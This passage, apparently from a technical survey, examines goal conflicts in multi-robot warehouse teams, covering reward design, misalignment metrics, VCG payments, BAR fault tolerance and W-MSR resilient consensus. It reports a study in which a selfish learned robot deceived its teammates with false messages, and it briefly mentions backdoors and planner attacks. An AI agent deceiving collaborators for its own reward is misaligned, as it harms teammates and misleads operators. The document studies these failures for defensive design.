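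Suppose five of the warehouse's ten robots belong to a leasing firm that the operator pays per delivery. The firm has a reason to give its robots the short trips. The plan would still cover every order, but the operator's own robots would be left with more of the long trips. The designer can detect this conflict in advance by planning the same day's orders twice, once with each owner's objective. The owners may disagree over any job that the two plans assign to different robots.

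A single owner can also create a conflict by rewarding each robot only for its own results. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained simulated agents in a game called Commons Harvest, where an agent earns one point for each apple it picks. Apples regrow faster where more of them remain, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Teams of two to four agents kept the patches alive, but teams of five to seven stripped them, leaving every agent worse off. An agent gets the whole benefit of each apple it picks but bears only a share of the lost regrowth, and that share shrinks as the team grows.

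A warning sign of goal conflict is that the team's total falls while each robot still does what its own reward favours. A designer can check for this by simulating the team twice, once with individual rewards and once with every robot rewarded for the team's total. If the team does clearly better in the second simulation, the individual rewards are probably at fault. Both simulations need the full number of robots, because a trial with three would have missed the collapse in Commons Harvest.

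Simulation is also a safer way to find goal conflicts than reading the reward rules. Willis and colleagues tested a mushroom-gathering game that appeared to favour selfishness, and found that agents earned more for themselves by gathering mushrooms that benefited everyone. A low team score doesn't prove a conflict, though. The seven apple pickers coordinated so badly that they collected less than one agent working alone, even with a shared reward.

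Conflicting instructions from users can be much easier to find. The shift manager might order all robots to stay out of aisle 6 until noon, while the packing supervisor tells robot 7 to fetch a parcel from that aisle by eleven. Each order is reasonable, but no plan satisfies both. Carichon and colleagues list incompatible user preferences among the causes of misalignment, but their position paper covers AI agents in general and reports no experiments with robots. The designer can write typical instructions as formal requirements, much as Deng and colleagues did for their fuzzer, and check whether any plan meets them all. If none does, the planner should report a failure. If it silently dropped the supervisor's order instead, the supervisor would learn of the conflict only when the parcel didn't arrive.

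The last source of goal conflict is an attacker who changes a robot's goal. The survey by Li and colleagues covers attacks that get a robot's planner to bypass its safety constraints and generate unsafe goals. It also covers backdoors, which are hidden triggers that bias the plan only when they appear. A robot with an altered goal may drive safely and on time to the wrong place, so a check for collisions or late arrivals could miss it. Before deployment, the designer can use a separate computer to compare the goal in each robot's plan with the order the planner issued. Passing this test doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the trigger may not appear during testing. A robot with an altered goal is compromised, so the designer has to treat it as Byzantine and can't rely on incentives.

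### A robot that learned to mislead its team

The corridor game gives a self-interested robot a motive to lie. If robot 1 can convince robot 2 that it is going to enter, perhaps by falsely reporting faulty brakes, robot 2 will wait and robot 1 will lose nothing. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) tested whether a robot would learn this kind of lie without anyone programming it to.

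They used simulated robots on a grid. The robots had no fixed message format. A neural network turned what each robot saw into a list of numbers, sent the list to nearby robots, and learned through trial and error which messages and moves earned the most reward. There were three tasks:

- Coverage: six robots had to visit every free cell of a cluttered area. A robot earned a point for each cell it reached before any other robot.
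- Split coverage: six robots started in the left half of the grid, and only cells in the right half earned points. A single cell connected the two halves.
- Path planning: 16 robots in a warehouse-like layout each had to reach their own goal without sharing a cell. A robot earned a point for every time step it spent at its goal, up to 50.

Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a cooperative team to maximise everyone's total reward. They then replaced one robot with a self-interested one, which learned to maximise only its own reward while the others' behaviour stayed fixed. They also tried a version in which this robot couldn't send messages. Finally, they let the cooperative robots resume training. The table gives the average reward per robot.

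| Task | Robots | All cooperative | Selfish robot silent | Selfish robot sends messages | After the others retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | cooperative | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | selfish | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | cooperative | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | selfish | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | cooperative | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| | selfish | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

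When the selfish robot could send messages, the cooperative robots' reward fell by about a third in the two coverage tasks and by 69% in path planning. Its messages caused most of this loss. Without them, it reduced the others' reward much less and earned less than they did in all three tasks, so selfishness benefited it only when it could communicate.

The path-planning result is the most worrying for a warehouse. The 15 cooperative robots lost about 20 points each, or 303 in total, while the selfish robot earned about 9 points more than a robot in the fully cooperative team. The others lost roughly 35 points for every point it gained. An operator who watched only the selfish robot's deliveries would think it was the best in the fleet.

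Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a second network to translate the cooperative robots' messages back into what those robots had seen. When they applied it to the selfish robot's messages, it gave false information about where that robot had been or where it was going, while the cooperative robots' messages were truthful. In the coverage tasks, the false messages also misled the other robots about which cells the team had already visited.

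Deception can therefore arise in a robot team without an attacker or a reward for deceiving. The selfish robot's reward just didn't depend on how its teammates did. But competition mattered. When Blumenkamp and Prorok put the selfish robot alone in one half of a divided grid, with the rest of the team working in the other, it learned no misleading messages because it had nothing to gain from them.

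The experiments are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in practice, because the training made lying easy to learn. The training method used the other robots' actions to update the selfish robot, so it reinforced any message that led a teammate to do something useful for the selfish robot. Blumenkamp and Prorok designed the method to bring out adversarial communication. The selfish robot also trained for 15 to 40 million time steps with teammates that couldn't adapt. A self-interested robot without these advantages might never learn to lie so effectively.

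Retraining restored the cooperative robots to between 91% and 96% of their original reward, and the selfish robot ended up worse off than when it had been silent. This is encouraging, but the team adapted to only one robot that was known to send false messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok left teams with more selfish robots, and cases where both sides keep learning, to future work. A working fleet may also be unable to stop and retrain, in which case it would need some way to filter messages as they arrive.

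The comparison between the silent and the talking robot may be the most useful part for designers. Before deploying a team that learns how to communicate, a designer can train one selfish robot against a copy of the team, once with the robot able to send messages and once without. If the robot gets much more reward when it can send messages, the team relies too heavily on the messages it receives.

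### Putting a number on misalignment

It would help to have one number for how badly a team's goals conflict. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, propose the probability that two agents picked at random hold incompatible goals. If any two different goals are completely incompatible, and n_g of the n agents hold goal g, the score is

misalignment = Σ 2 n_g n_h / (n(n − 1)),

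where the sum runs over each pair of different goals g and h. Goals that only partly conflict count for less. A score of 0 means that no goals conflict.

Suppose eight warehouse robots aim to deliver parcels and the two suspects aim to delay them. The score is 2 × 8 × 2 / 90, or about 0.36. With only one saboteur, it falls to 0.20. Suppose instead that there is no saboteur, but five robots have orders to clear the north dock first and the other five the south dock. If these goals are completely incompatible, the score is 0.56, the highest possible for ten robots with two goals. By this measure, the disagreement over docks is nearly three times as bad as a single saboteur. The score reflects how many robots disagree, but not how much damage they can do. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out power relations between agents.

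The corridor game shows a second weakness, which is that the score depends on how the goals are worded. If robots 1 and 2 both have the goal "deliver parcels quickly", the score is 0, because identical goals never conflict under this definition. Yet the two robots can still block aisle 3. The designer could reword the goals as "robot 1 goes first" and "robot 2 goes first", and the score would rise to 1. A planner therefore can't use the score to judge whether the aisle is safe.

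Averaging can also hide the conflicts that matter most. The full model scores several problem areas separately, weights each by its importance to the agents, and takes the mean. Kierans and colleagues applied it to autonomous vehicles and pedestrians, with eight areas ranging from pedestrian collisions to keeping an appropriate speed. When there are equal numbers of vehicles and pedestrians and their goals conflict completely, the study's weights give a score of about 0.35 for pedestrian collisions but only 0.11 overall, because the other seven areas matter much less to pedestrians and lower the mean.

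The table of conflicts behind the score is more useful to a planner than the score itself. It lists which goals conflict, what they conflict over and how strongly, so the planner could use it to keep two robots with conflicting goals out of the same aisle. However, building the table requires knowing the robots' goals, and a compromised robot won't reveal its own.

Willis and colleagues measure the strength of the incentive to act selfishly. They first developed the measure for simple games in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023). Each agent keeps a share of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation is still in their interest, so a low level means a serious conflict. For Commons Harvest, the level was between 0.29 and 0.33.

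For example, suppose a robot can clear a fallen carton at a cost of 10 seconds, which saves each of the other nine robots 2 seconds. The team gains 8 seconds, but a robot that counts only its own time will drive around the carton. If robots share rewards, the one that clears it bears 10s of the cost and receives a ninth of what the others pass on:

−10s + (1 − s) × 18/9 > 0, which gives s < 1/6.

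The robots would have to give away more than five-sixths of their rewards before clearing the carton became worthwhile, so small bonuses for helpfulness won't be enough for the designer to solve the problem.

This measure doesn't help with aisle 3, where the robots can't settle who goes first even if they share their losses equally. An older measure, the price of anarchy, is more useful there because it compares the worst stable outcome with the best possible one. In the corridor game, the two robots together lose about 8.3 when they choose at random and 3 when one gives way, so leaving the choice to them can make their combined loss almost 2.8 times what it would be under a simple rule.

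## Planning with robots that pursue their own interests

In the corridor game, two robots lost much less when a rule decided who went first. The operator can fix that rule in advance, let the robots negotiate, work out what self-interested robots would settle on, or charge for the right of way. Most of these options need information that only the robots have, such as how badly a delay would affect them, and a self-interested robot may misreport it.

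### Fixed priorities and negotiation

The simplest rule is to have robots plan in a fixed order. *Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding* (Riehl, Schlapbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called token passing, in which only the robot holding a token may plan. It reserves each place and edge on its route for a particular time step, and robots that plan later must avoid those reservations. Robots can't gain by lying about how badly a detour would affect them, because they aren't asked. But a robot that plans late may get a long detour even when an earlier one could have let it through with almost no loss to itself. In the paper's simulated warehouse, on grids of 5 to 15 cells a side, token passing consistently completed the fewest tasks of the four methods compared.

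The other three methods use negotiation. Each robot first plans its best route as if it were alone. When two routes clash, each robot works out how many extra steps it would need to avoid the other. Under the "egoistic" rule, a robot agrees to replan at another's request only if this adds no steps to its route. Under the "altruistic" rule, the robot with the smaller detour replans, so a robot that needs 2 extra steps gives way to one that needs 5.

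The last method adds credits, which Riehl and colleagues call karma. A robot that gives way gains one credit for each extra step in its detour, and the other robot loses the same number. The rule then compares each robot's detour plus a weighted share of its credits, so a robot that has often given way is less likely to have to give way again. This method was about as efficient as the others and made delivery times more even.

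The altruistic and karma rules both rely on robots to report their detours honestly. The robot that needs 2 extra steps could claim 6 and make the other one move. Karma also creates a new reason to lie, since a robot that expects to give way anyway can exaggerate its detour slightly and collect extra credits. This reliance on honesty is a problem if a leasing firm programs five of the ten robots, but not if the operator programs all ten and nobody has tampered with them.

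### Finding a plan that no robot wants to leave

Jordán and Onaindia take selfishness as given. Their program for predicting delays and detours finds a stable joint plan in four steps:

1. Each robot lists a few plans and what each is worth. In the experiments, a plan was worth 10 points per goal minus one point per time step.
2. For each combination of one plan per robot, the program works out a schedule, and each step of delay costs a robot a point.
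3. The resulting values go into a table with one cell per combination.
4. The program searches the table for a Nash equilibrium.

The second step is itself a game. The program builds a tree of every possible sequence of moves, then works backwards from the ends, choosing the best option for whichever robot moves at each point. One of the paper's small examples works like a crossing that B can enter at once and leave a step later, while A needs one step to reach it. Both plans are worth 10. B finishes on time if it enters at once but late if it holds back, so it goes first and gets 10. A waits one step and gets 9.

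This outcome is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning no robot could do better by changing its own choices from any point in the tree onwards. The definition rules out empty threats. A might threaten to block the crossing unless B waits, but B can ignore this because blocking it would delay A too. The delay may not matter to a compromised robot, so B cannot safely ignore the same threat from one.

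In the first experiment with the full table, A's best plan was worth 17 and B's was worth 18. The two plans clashed and both robots finished two steps late, so A got 15 and B got 16. This pair of plans was still stable, because switching to another plan would have left A with at most 8 and B with at most 9.

A stable plan can also be a poor one. When Jordán and Onaindia raised the penalty to 3.5 points per step of delay, they reported a single equilibrium, in which both robots pursued two goals, finished two steps late and got 9 each. If B had pursued only one goal, neither robot would have been late, and A would have got 16 while B still got 9. According to the values in their table, neither robot could gain by leaving that outcome either, so it seems to be a second equilibrium that they overlooked. A designer who uses this method should list all the equilibria and pick the best one for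 the team, since B has no reason to prefer the outcome that helps A.

Jordán and Onaindia tested only two robots with three or four plans each. Their program also needs the value of each plan to each robot as input. If the robots report these values themselves, the program may compute the stable plan from false ones.

### Charging for the corridor

Suppose A and B reach aisle 3 at the same time. A would lose 4 units by waiting and B would lose 6, so B should go first. If the planner simply favours whichever robot reports the larger loss, both have a reason to exaggerate.

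The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, named after three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973, removes that reason by charging each robot for the harm it does to the others. In the form that Chakrabarti and Dixit (2026), in *Paying for Space*, use, robot i pays

t_i = (the others' total cost under the chosen plan) − (the others' lowest possible total cost if i were absent),

with both costs based on what the robots reported. If B were absent, A wouldn't have to wait, so B pays 4 − 0 = 4. A pays nothing because it doesn't delay B.

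Now suppose A claims that waiting would cost it 7.

| A's stated cost | Goes first | A's waiting cost | A's payment | A's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 (false) | A | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A gets the slot but ends up 2 units worse off than if it had told the truth. B can't gain by lying either. It still pays 4 if it claims anything above 4, and if it claims less than 4, it has to wait and loses 6.

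The rule works for larger problems because a robot's own cost plus its payment always equals the team's total cost minus an amount that the robot can't influence. In the table, the team's total is 4 when A tells the truth and 6 when it lies. A selfish robot therefore does best when the planner finds the lowest-cost plan for the whole team, and the planner needs true costs to do that.

The operator has to keep B's payment. If it went to A as compensation, A could claim a cost of 5.9, still lose the slot, and collect 5.9 instead of 4. Robots with the same owner can also cheat by understating their costs to lower each other's prices. The operator can prevent this by treating the leasing firm as a single participant that states costs and pays for all five of its robots.

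Whether payments are worth the trouble depends on how much deliveries vary in urgency. If the planner tossed a coin at aisle 3, the average loss would be 5 units, only one more than with VCG. If the waiting costs were 1 and 9, the average loss from a coin toss would still be 5 units, but the loss with VCG would be 1.

### Keeping robots truthful when the planner is approximate

*Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended these payments from one corridor to whole routes. Each robot reports the value of reaching its goal and its cost per time step. The planner then tries to maximise the robots' welfare, which is the total value of their arrivals minus the total cost of their travel.

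Finding the best set of routes is NP-hard, so planners for large fleets usually use approximate solutions. With these, VCG generally no longer makes honesty each robot's best strategy. Suppose an approximate planner finds a plan with a total cost of 10 when A is honest, but happens to find one with a true total cost of 8 when A exaggerates. A's own loss changes by the same amount as the team's total cost, so lying makes A 2 units better off.

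Friedrich and colleagues avoid this with a condition called maximal-in-range. The planner may consider only some of the possible plans, but the robots' reports must not affect which plans it considers, and it must choose the best of those plans according to the reports. Lying can make the planner choose a worse plan from this set, but it can't add a better one. They built three planners that meet the condition and compared them with first-come-first-served, which uses a single random order and no payments.

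| Planner | Plans it chooses from | Is truth-telling optimal? | Scale and plan quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment-CBS | all plans | yes | best plans, but running time can grow exponentially |
| Exhaustive priority search | plans from every order its search reaches | yes | approximate, and scales about as poorly |
| Monte Carlo prioritised planning | plans from a fixed number of random orders | yes | more than a thousand robots, with no guaranteed quality |
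| First-come-first-served | one plan from one random order | yes, as it ignores reported costs | fastest, with the lowest welfare |
| EECBS, a standard approximate planner | depends on the reported costs | no | not part of the comparison |

The Monte Carlo planner is the most useful for big fleets. Ten robots can plan one at a time in 3,628,800 different orders. The planner draws, say, 100 of these orders before it reads any reports, computes the routes for each, and picks the plan with the highest reported welfare. It uses the same list of plans to set payments. For each robot, it finds the plan with the highest reported welfare for the others and charges the robot the difference between their welfare under that plan and under the chosen one, so it doesn't have to plan again without that robot.

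In one simulation this planner handled 1,810 robots on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. It produced better plans than first-come-first-served, but no single figure usefully describes how much quality it gives up. Friedrich and colleagues found that they could widen its advantage over first-come-first-served as much as they wanted by making the robots' costs vary more. For the warehouse team, Payment-CBS needs one search for the plan and ten more for the payments, which is probably a manageable amount of computation.

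With 1,810 robots, nearly all the payments were zero or very small because most robots barely delayed the others. This is good news for an operator worried about billing disputes, but the simulation reduced congestion by letting robots wait in private garages until their routes were clear and disappear when they reached their goals. A real robot still takes up space at the packing station after it arrives, so payments there would probably be higher.

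### Newer payment schemes

Combining payments with approximate planning remains difficult. Chakrabarti and Dixit divide shared airspace among aircraft whose operators have private preferences about time and fuel. Their ideal problem is too hard to solve directly, so they split it into three stages that may miss the best overall plan. They acknowledge that the VCG guarantee doesn't carry over and call their method "incentive-aware rather than strategyproof". They compare honest and false reports in simulations, which can show that particular lies don't benefit an operator but can't rule out that others would.

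Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026), in *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, object that the planners of Friedrich and colleagues can leave some robots far better off than others. Their own method discards any plan in which two robots' welfare differs by more than a set amount, and adds payments meant to keep robots honest. They state as a theorem that telling the truth is always a robot's best strategy, but they give no proof, and there is reason to doubt it. A robot's welfare depends on its cost per step, which the robot itself reports. If the fairness test uses those reports, a robot can change which plans pass by lying. Choosing from a fixed list of plans prevents this kind of influence.

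Another idea, which Wang and colleagues suggest as future work, is to hold a small auction at each conflict. SocialMAPF is an earlier planner of this type, but Friedrich and colleagues point out that the analysis behind its claim of truthfulness covers only robots that plan one move ahead. A robot that plans its whole route might lose one auction on purpose to get a better position in the next.

Without a central planner, robots can also cheat in the computation itself. In *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks*, Zhong and Angeli (2025) design incentives for agents that solve a shared problem by exchanging intermediate results. They prove that self-interested agents do best by taking part and following the algorithm.

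### A compromised robot that doesn't mind paying

All of these schemes assume that payments affect how robots behave. If an intruder has reprogrammed A to cause delays, A can claim a waiting cost of 1,000 every time it meets B. A will then always go first and pay 6, and no price will deter it.

A budget limits this. With 60 units, A can buy ten slots at 6 each before it has to wait like everyone else. Each payment equals the delay cost that A imposes on the others, so A can do at most 60 units of reported harm this way, and the two suspects together could do 120.

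But the budget limits only the harm A can do through the plan. If A pays 6 for the slot and then parks in the aisle, the others lose far more than 6. A can also do damage without spending anything. If it knows roughly how much B loses by waiting, it can claim 5.9 and let B win. B then pays 5.9 per slot instead of 4, so its 60 units last for ten trips instead of 15.

Budgets also give robots less reason to be honest. A self-interested robot with little budget left may understate how urgent its current trip is, to save budget for a more urgent one later. The operator has to choose between a small budget, which may strand robots with urgent parcels, and a large one, which gives a compromised robot more slots to waste.

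### Selfish and Byzantine robots in the same team

Payments can fail if even one robot ignores them. Ordinary Byzantine fault tolerance works only if the number of robots that deviate stays within a limit, and all ten might deviate if they benefit from it. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues tried to handle both problems in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (2005), with a model that includes both Byzantine and rational (self-interested) members. The model also allows for altruistic members, which follow the protocol even when deviating would benefit them, much like the honest robots in the warehouse. Their protocols still work without any altruistic members.

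These protocols need 3f + 2 members, one more than ordinary Byzantine agreement needs. Eight robots are enough for f = 2, so the warehouse team is large enough to tolerate its two suspects. A third would require eleven robots.

The group needs the extra member because of a conflict of interest. Members take turns proposing a decision for the whole group, such as the day's timetable for aisle 3. If the proposer is slow, the others want to record a blank and move on, but the proposer prefers to stall until they accept its proposal. The protocol therefore excludes the proposer from the steps that close its own turn, so the group needs one more member to reach the required number.

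Cheating is easiest to punish when it leaves evidence. The group expels any member that signs two contradictory messages. A failure to reply is harder to prove, because an outsider can't tell whether one member failed to answer or the other never asked. Aiyer and colleagues solve this by having each member stop dealing with any member that owes it a message. A selfish member then answers, because it will need the others' help when its own turn comes.

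The protocol also prevents members from saving effort by lying. To avoid sending a long message, a member might falsely report that a proposal never arrived, so the protocol makes that report as long as the longest possible proposal. Members that respond at the wrong time have to send extra messages as a penance.

These incentives depend on what the members want. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational members value the service far more than the resources they put into it, and that they prepare for the worst that f Byzantine members could do. Proving that a protocol works means checking, for every message, that nobody gains by withholding it, changing it, or sending it early or late. In *BAR Games*, Clement, Napper and colleagues later set out a general method for simplifying these proofs.

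Aiyer and colleagues tested their system on computers that backed up one another's files, a much less demanding setting than a warehouse. Over a wired network, a round of agreement took less than 60 milliseconds with five members and about 175 milliseconds with 23. But members waited 10 seconds before giving up on a slow proposer, which is acceptable for agreeing on a timetable but too long for two robots about to meet at a crossing. Expulsion is also less effective against robots, because an expelled robot is still on the warehouse floor.

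The leasing firm poses a more immediate problem for the model, because Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational members don't collude and count any that do as Byzantine. The firm's five robots all serve one owner, so if they coordinate their lies, f is at least 5 and the team would need at least 17 robots. It would be cheaper for the operator to change the contract so that the firm is paid by distance instead of per delivery, which would remove much of its reason to favour short trips.

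## Reaching agreement when some robots send false values

Payments don't deter a robot that an intruder has reprogrammed, so the honest robots need a way to agree despite the false values it sends. Lamport and colleagues' voting algorithm takes too many messages for a number that keeps changing, such as how many seconds it takes to cross aisle 3. Robot teams often use averaging instead, which needs only one short broadcast per robot in each round but is very easy to attack without protection.

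### How one robot can steer an average

In the basic method, called linear consensus, each robot repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours':

x_i(t + 1) = Σ w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_j(t) is robot j's value in round t. The sum runs over robot i and its neighbours (the robots it hears directly), and the weights w_ij are positive and add up to 1. If every robot follows the rule and the links connect the whole team, the values move closer together until the differences no longer matter.

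Suppose robot 1 estimates that aisle 3 takes 10 seconds to cross. Four honest neighbours report 9, 10, 11 and 12, and robot 4, which is compromised, reports 100. With equal weights, robot 1's new value is

(10 + 9 + 10 + 11 + 12 + 100) / 6 = 25.3.

Robot 4 does more damage if it keeps repeating the lie. If nine honest robots start at 10 and all hear robot 4 say 100 in every round, their values rise to 19 after one round and 57 after seven, and eventually approach 100. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) point out in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* that a single robot can bring the whole team to any value it chooses by never changing its own. Nothing looks wrong from inside the team, because the robots still end up agreeing.

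### Discarding the extreme values

LeBlanc and colleagues' remedy is the weighted mean-subsequence-reduced algorithm, or W-MSR, in which each robot discards extreme values before it averages. The designer first sets F, which is how papers on this method write f. In each round, a robot then does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
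3. Of the values below its own, it discards the F smallest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It averages the values that remain, including its own.

With F = 1, robot 1 discards the 100 and the 9, and its new value is (10 + 10 + 11 + 12) / 4 = 10.75. The 9 was an honest report, but discarding it hardly changes the result.

Now suppose robot 9 is also compromised and reports 90. With F still at 1, robot 1 discards only the 100 and the 9, and the 90 stays in:

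(10 + 10 + 11 + 12 + 90) / 5 = 26.6.

This is worse than plain averaging with one liar. Setting F = 2 brings the result back to 10.75, because robot 1 then discards both false values. The designer has to choose F before knowing how many robots are compromised. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) lists this as the first of the method's limits. The protection is lost if F is too small, but if F is too large, the robots discard good information and need more links than necessary.

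If at most F robots lie, the honest robots' values always stay between the lowest and highest values they started with. Suppose a false value above robot 1's own survives the trimming. Robot 1 must then have discarded F other values at least as high. Since one of the liars sent the surviving value, at least one of the discarded values came from an honest robot. The surviving false value is therefore no higher than a value an honest robot reported. The same argument applies to false values below robot 1's own.

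This safety guarantee holds however the robots are linked. But it doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

### Why many links are not enough

LeBlanc and colleagues give an example in which eight robots never agree, even though all of them are honest. The robots are in two groups of four, and each receives values from everyone in its own group and two robots in the other. Suppose the first group estimates 10 seconds for the aisle, the second estimates 20, and F = 2. A robot in the first group receives exactly two values above its own, both from the other group, and discards them. Robots in the second group discard the two 10s in the same way, so no robot ever changes its value.

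This network has plenty of links by the usual measure. Its connectivity is 5, meaning that an attacker would have to remove at least five robots to cut the rest off from one another. W-MSR still fails here, even though 2F + 1 is also 5, so Wardega and colleagues are mistaken in writing that the method works whenever the connectivity is at least 2F + 1. The mistake is easy to make because that connectivity does suffice for some other methods, in which the robots know how the network is laid out and can follow information along separate paths. A W-MSR robot uses only the values its neighbours send. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) had already warned that having many neighbours or high connectivity doesn't guarantee agreement.

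Agreement depends on whether some robot hears from enough robots in the other group that it can't discard all their values. LeBlanc and colleagues call a network r-robust if, for any two groups of robots with no members in common, at least one group contains a robot with at least r neighbours outside its own group. The eight-robot network is 2-robust but not 3-robust, since no robot in either group of four has three neighbours in the other. If one robot had a third link to the other group, it would keep one of that group's values after trimming, and its own value would start to change.

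But that one well-placed robot might be the compromised one. A stricter measure, (r, s)-robustness, covers this case. It requires that, for any two non-overlapping groups, either every robot in one of the groups has at least r neighbours outside that group, or at least s robots across the two groups have at least r neighbours outside their own group.

The condition that a team needs depends on whether F limits the liars in the whole team or only those among each honest robot's neighbours, and on whether a liar must send everyone the same value. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022), the second factor depends on how the robots use radio, because a broadcast gives all its receivers the same message, while separate messages to each neighbour let an attacker send conflicting values.

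| What a Byzantine robot sends | What F limits | Condition for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same value to all | Liars in the whole team | The network must be (F + 1, F + 1)-robust, and this is enough |
| Same value to all | Liars among any honest robot's neighbours | (2F + 1)-robust is enough; less than (F + 1)-robust is too little |
| Different values | Either | The links among the honest robots alone must be (F + 1)-robust, and this is enough |

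The gap in the second row can matter in practice. LeBlanc and colleagues construct a 2F-robust network, one short of the sufficient condition, in which the robots never agree.

### What the ten delivery robots need

The condition in the last row is hard to check directly because it depends on which robots are honest, and the operator doesn't know that. A simpler test is whether the whole network is (2F + 1)-robust. If it is, removing the liars takes at most F neighbours from each honest robot, so the honest robots' own network is at least (F + 1)-robust.

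This test needs a fairly large team. Split n robots into two halves, as evenly as possible. A robot can't have more neighbours in the other half than there are robots in it, so no network is more than n/2-robust, rounded up. To reach 2F + 1, the team needs

n ≥ 4F + 1.

That means at least nine robots for F = 2 and 13 for F = 3. The warehouse team of ten can therefore meet the requirement for its two suspect robots, but not for three.

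The test requires 4F + 1 robots, but W-MSR itself can work with fewer. If all the robots can hear one another, the honest ones form a fully linked network of n − F robots, whose robustness is (n − F)/2, rounded up. The last row of the table requires a robustness of at least F + 1, so n must be at least 3F + 1, the same as for exact agreement with unsigned messages. Ten robots in full contact could therefore tolerate three liars, even though they fail the simpler test. They could tolerate four if the liars had to send everyone the same value. This is a good reason to make the robots broadcast their estimates openly instead of sending them one by one, though a compromised robot might still send a different value later, when other robots are in range.

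Steel shelves will block some of the links. For F = 2, the ten-robot team still passes the simpler test after losing any four two-way links, but it can fail after losing five. It fails if one robot loses all five and is left with only four neighbours. It also fails if the lost links are between five separate pairs of robots. If the team is then divided into two groups, with one robot from each pair in each group, each robot has only four neighbours in the opposite group, so the network is only 4-robust. Every robot still hears eight others in this case, so an operator who only counted neighbours would miss the problem.

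In the second case the exact condition still holds, whichever two robots are compromised. The operator can check this by leaving out each of the 45 possible pairs of suspects in turn and testing the remaining eight robots. Trying every pair is important because, as Pirani and colleagues point out, an attacker can pick the one robot that holds a network together, while a random fault is unlikely to hit it. LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient way to test the robustness of a large network, because the number of groups to compare grows very quickly as robots are added. Ten robots give 28,501 pairs of groups, which a computer can check almost instantly.

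If nine robots form a 5-robust network, adding a tenth keeps the network 5-robust as long as the new robot receives values from any five of them. So one robot can work behind the shelves if it stays in contact with five others. For teams with sparser links, *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) develops a version of the method in which robots also use values that others relay to them.

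Moving robots can reach agreement without maintaining the required links all the time if the network is (2F + 1)-robust at least once in every fixed number of rounds. LeBlanc and colleagues tested a similar result for a single malicious robot, the one with the most links, in a simulation of 14 robots whose values started between 0 and 1. With plain averaging, the malicious robot pulled the others out of their starting range and prevented agreement. With W-MSR, the others stayed in that range and agreed. They still agreed, but more slowly, when LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half the links in nine out of every ten rounds.

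### Agreed values can be wrong, and news can get lost

W-MSR guarantees that the honest robots agree on a value within the range of their starting values, but that value may be wrong. LeBlanc and colleagues note that the malicious robot in their simulation could still have led the others to any value between 0 and 1 by starting at that value and never changing it. A wider range of honest starting values gives a malicious robot more values to choose from. If all the honest robots measure the aisle with the same badly calibrated sensor, the true value may lie outside that range.

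A value within the range can also be dangerous. Suppose robot 3 is carrying a heavy load and can safely pass the packing station at only 0.5 metres per second, while the others can pass at 2. The others will discard 0.5 as an extreme value, and the team may settle on a speed that makes robot 3 overshoot. Averaging, with or without trimming, is therefore a poor way to set safety limits, and each robot should have its own limit that no agreement can raise.

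Trimming also makes it hard for the team to learn something that only a few robots have seen. Say all ten robots hold 10 seconds for aisle 3, and then a spill raises the true time to 40. Only robots 1 and 2 have driven through it. With F = 2, the other eight discard both 40s and stay at 10. If robots 1 and 2 follow the rule as well, each discards two of the eight 10s and averages the rest:

(40 + 40 + 6 × 10) / 8 = 17.5.

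After another round, the two robots' values are about 11.9, and the team soon agrees on 10 again. The new information is lost even though both robots were right and no robot sent a false value.

Robots 1 and 2 could instead keep reporting 40 for as long as they measure it, but the others would still discard their reports. If a third honest robot also measured and reported 40, the others would keep one of the three 40s and gradually move towards it. In general, the others respond to a change only if at least F + 1 honest robots witness it. Wardega and colleagues consider this requirement one of the main obstacles to using W-MSR in large teams. Their alternative, in which robots accuse one another of misbehaving, needs only one honest witness.

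Lowering F can't safely remove this delay, because a team that accepts a change after two robots report it can be deceived by two lying robots. Requiring three reports before closing an aisle involves the same trade-off. The operator can still make sure that more robots see important changes, for example by sending two extra robots past a reported spill.

Even F + 1 witnesses may not be enough if the links are sparse. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) studies teams in which some robots, the leaders, hold a fixed value that the rest should adopt. It shows that a (2F + 1)-robust network with F + 1 leaders can fail, because the few robots that hear all the leaders might be the compromised ones. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses a stricter condition that guarantees the followers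 adopt the leaders' value, and controllers that keep the robots positioned to satisfy it.

### Agreeing on a place

Robots choosing a meeting point on the warehouse floor can run W-MSR once for x and once for y. This keeps each coordinate within the range of the honest robots' values, but the resulting point may be far from all the honest robots.

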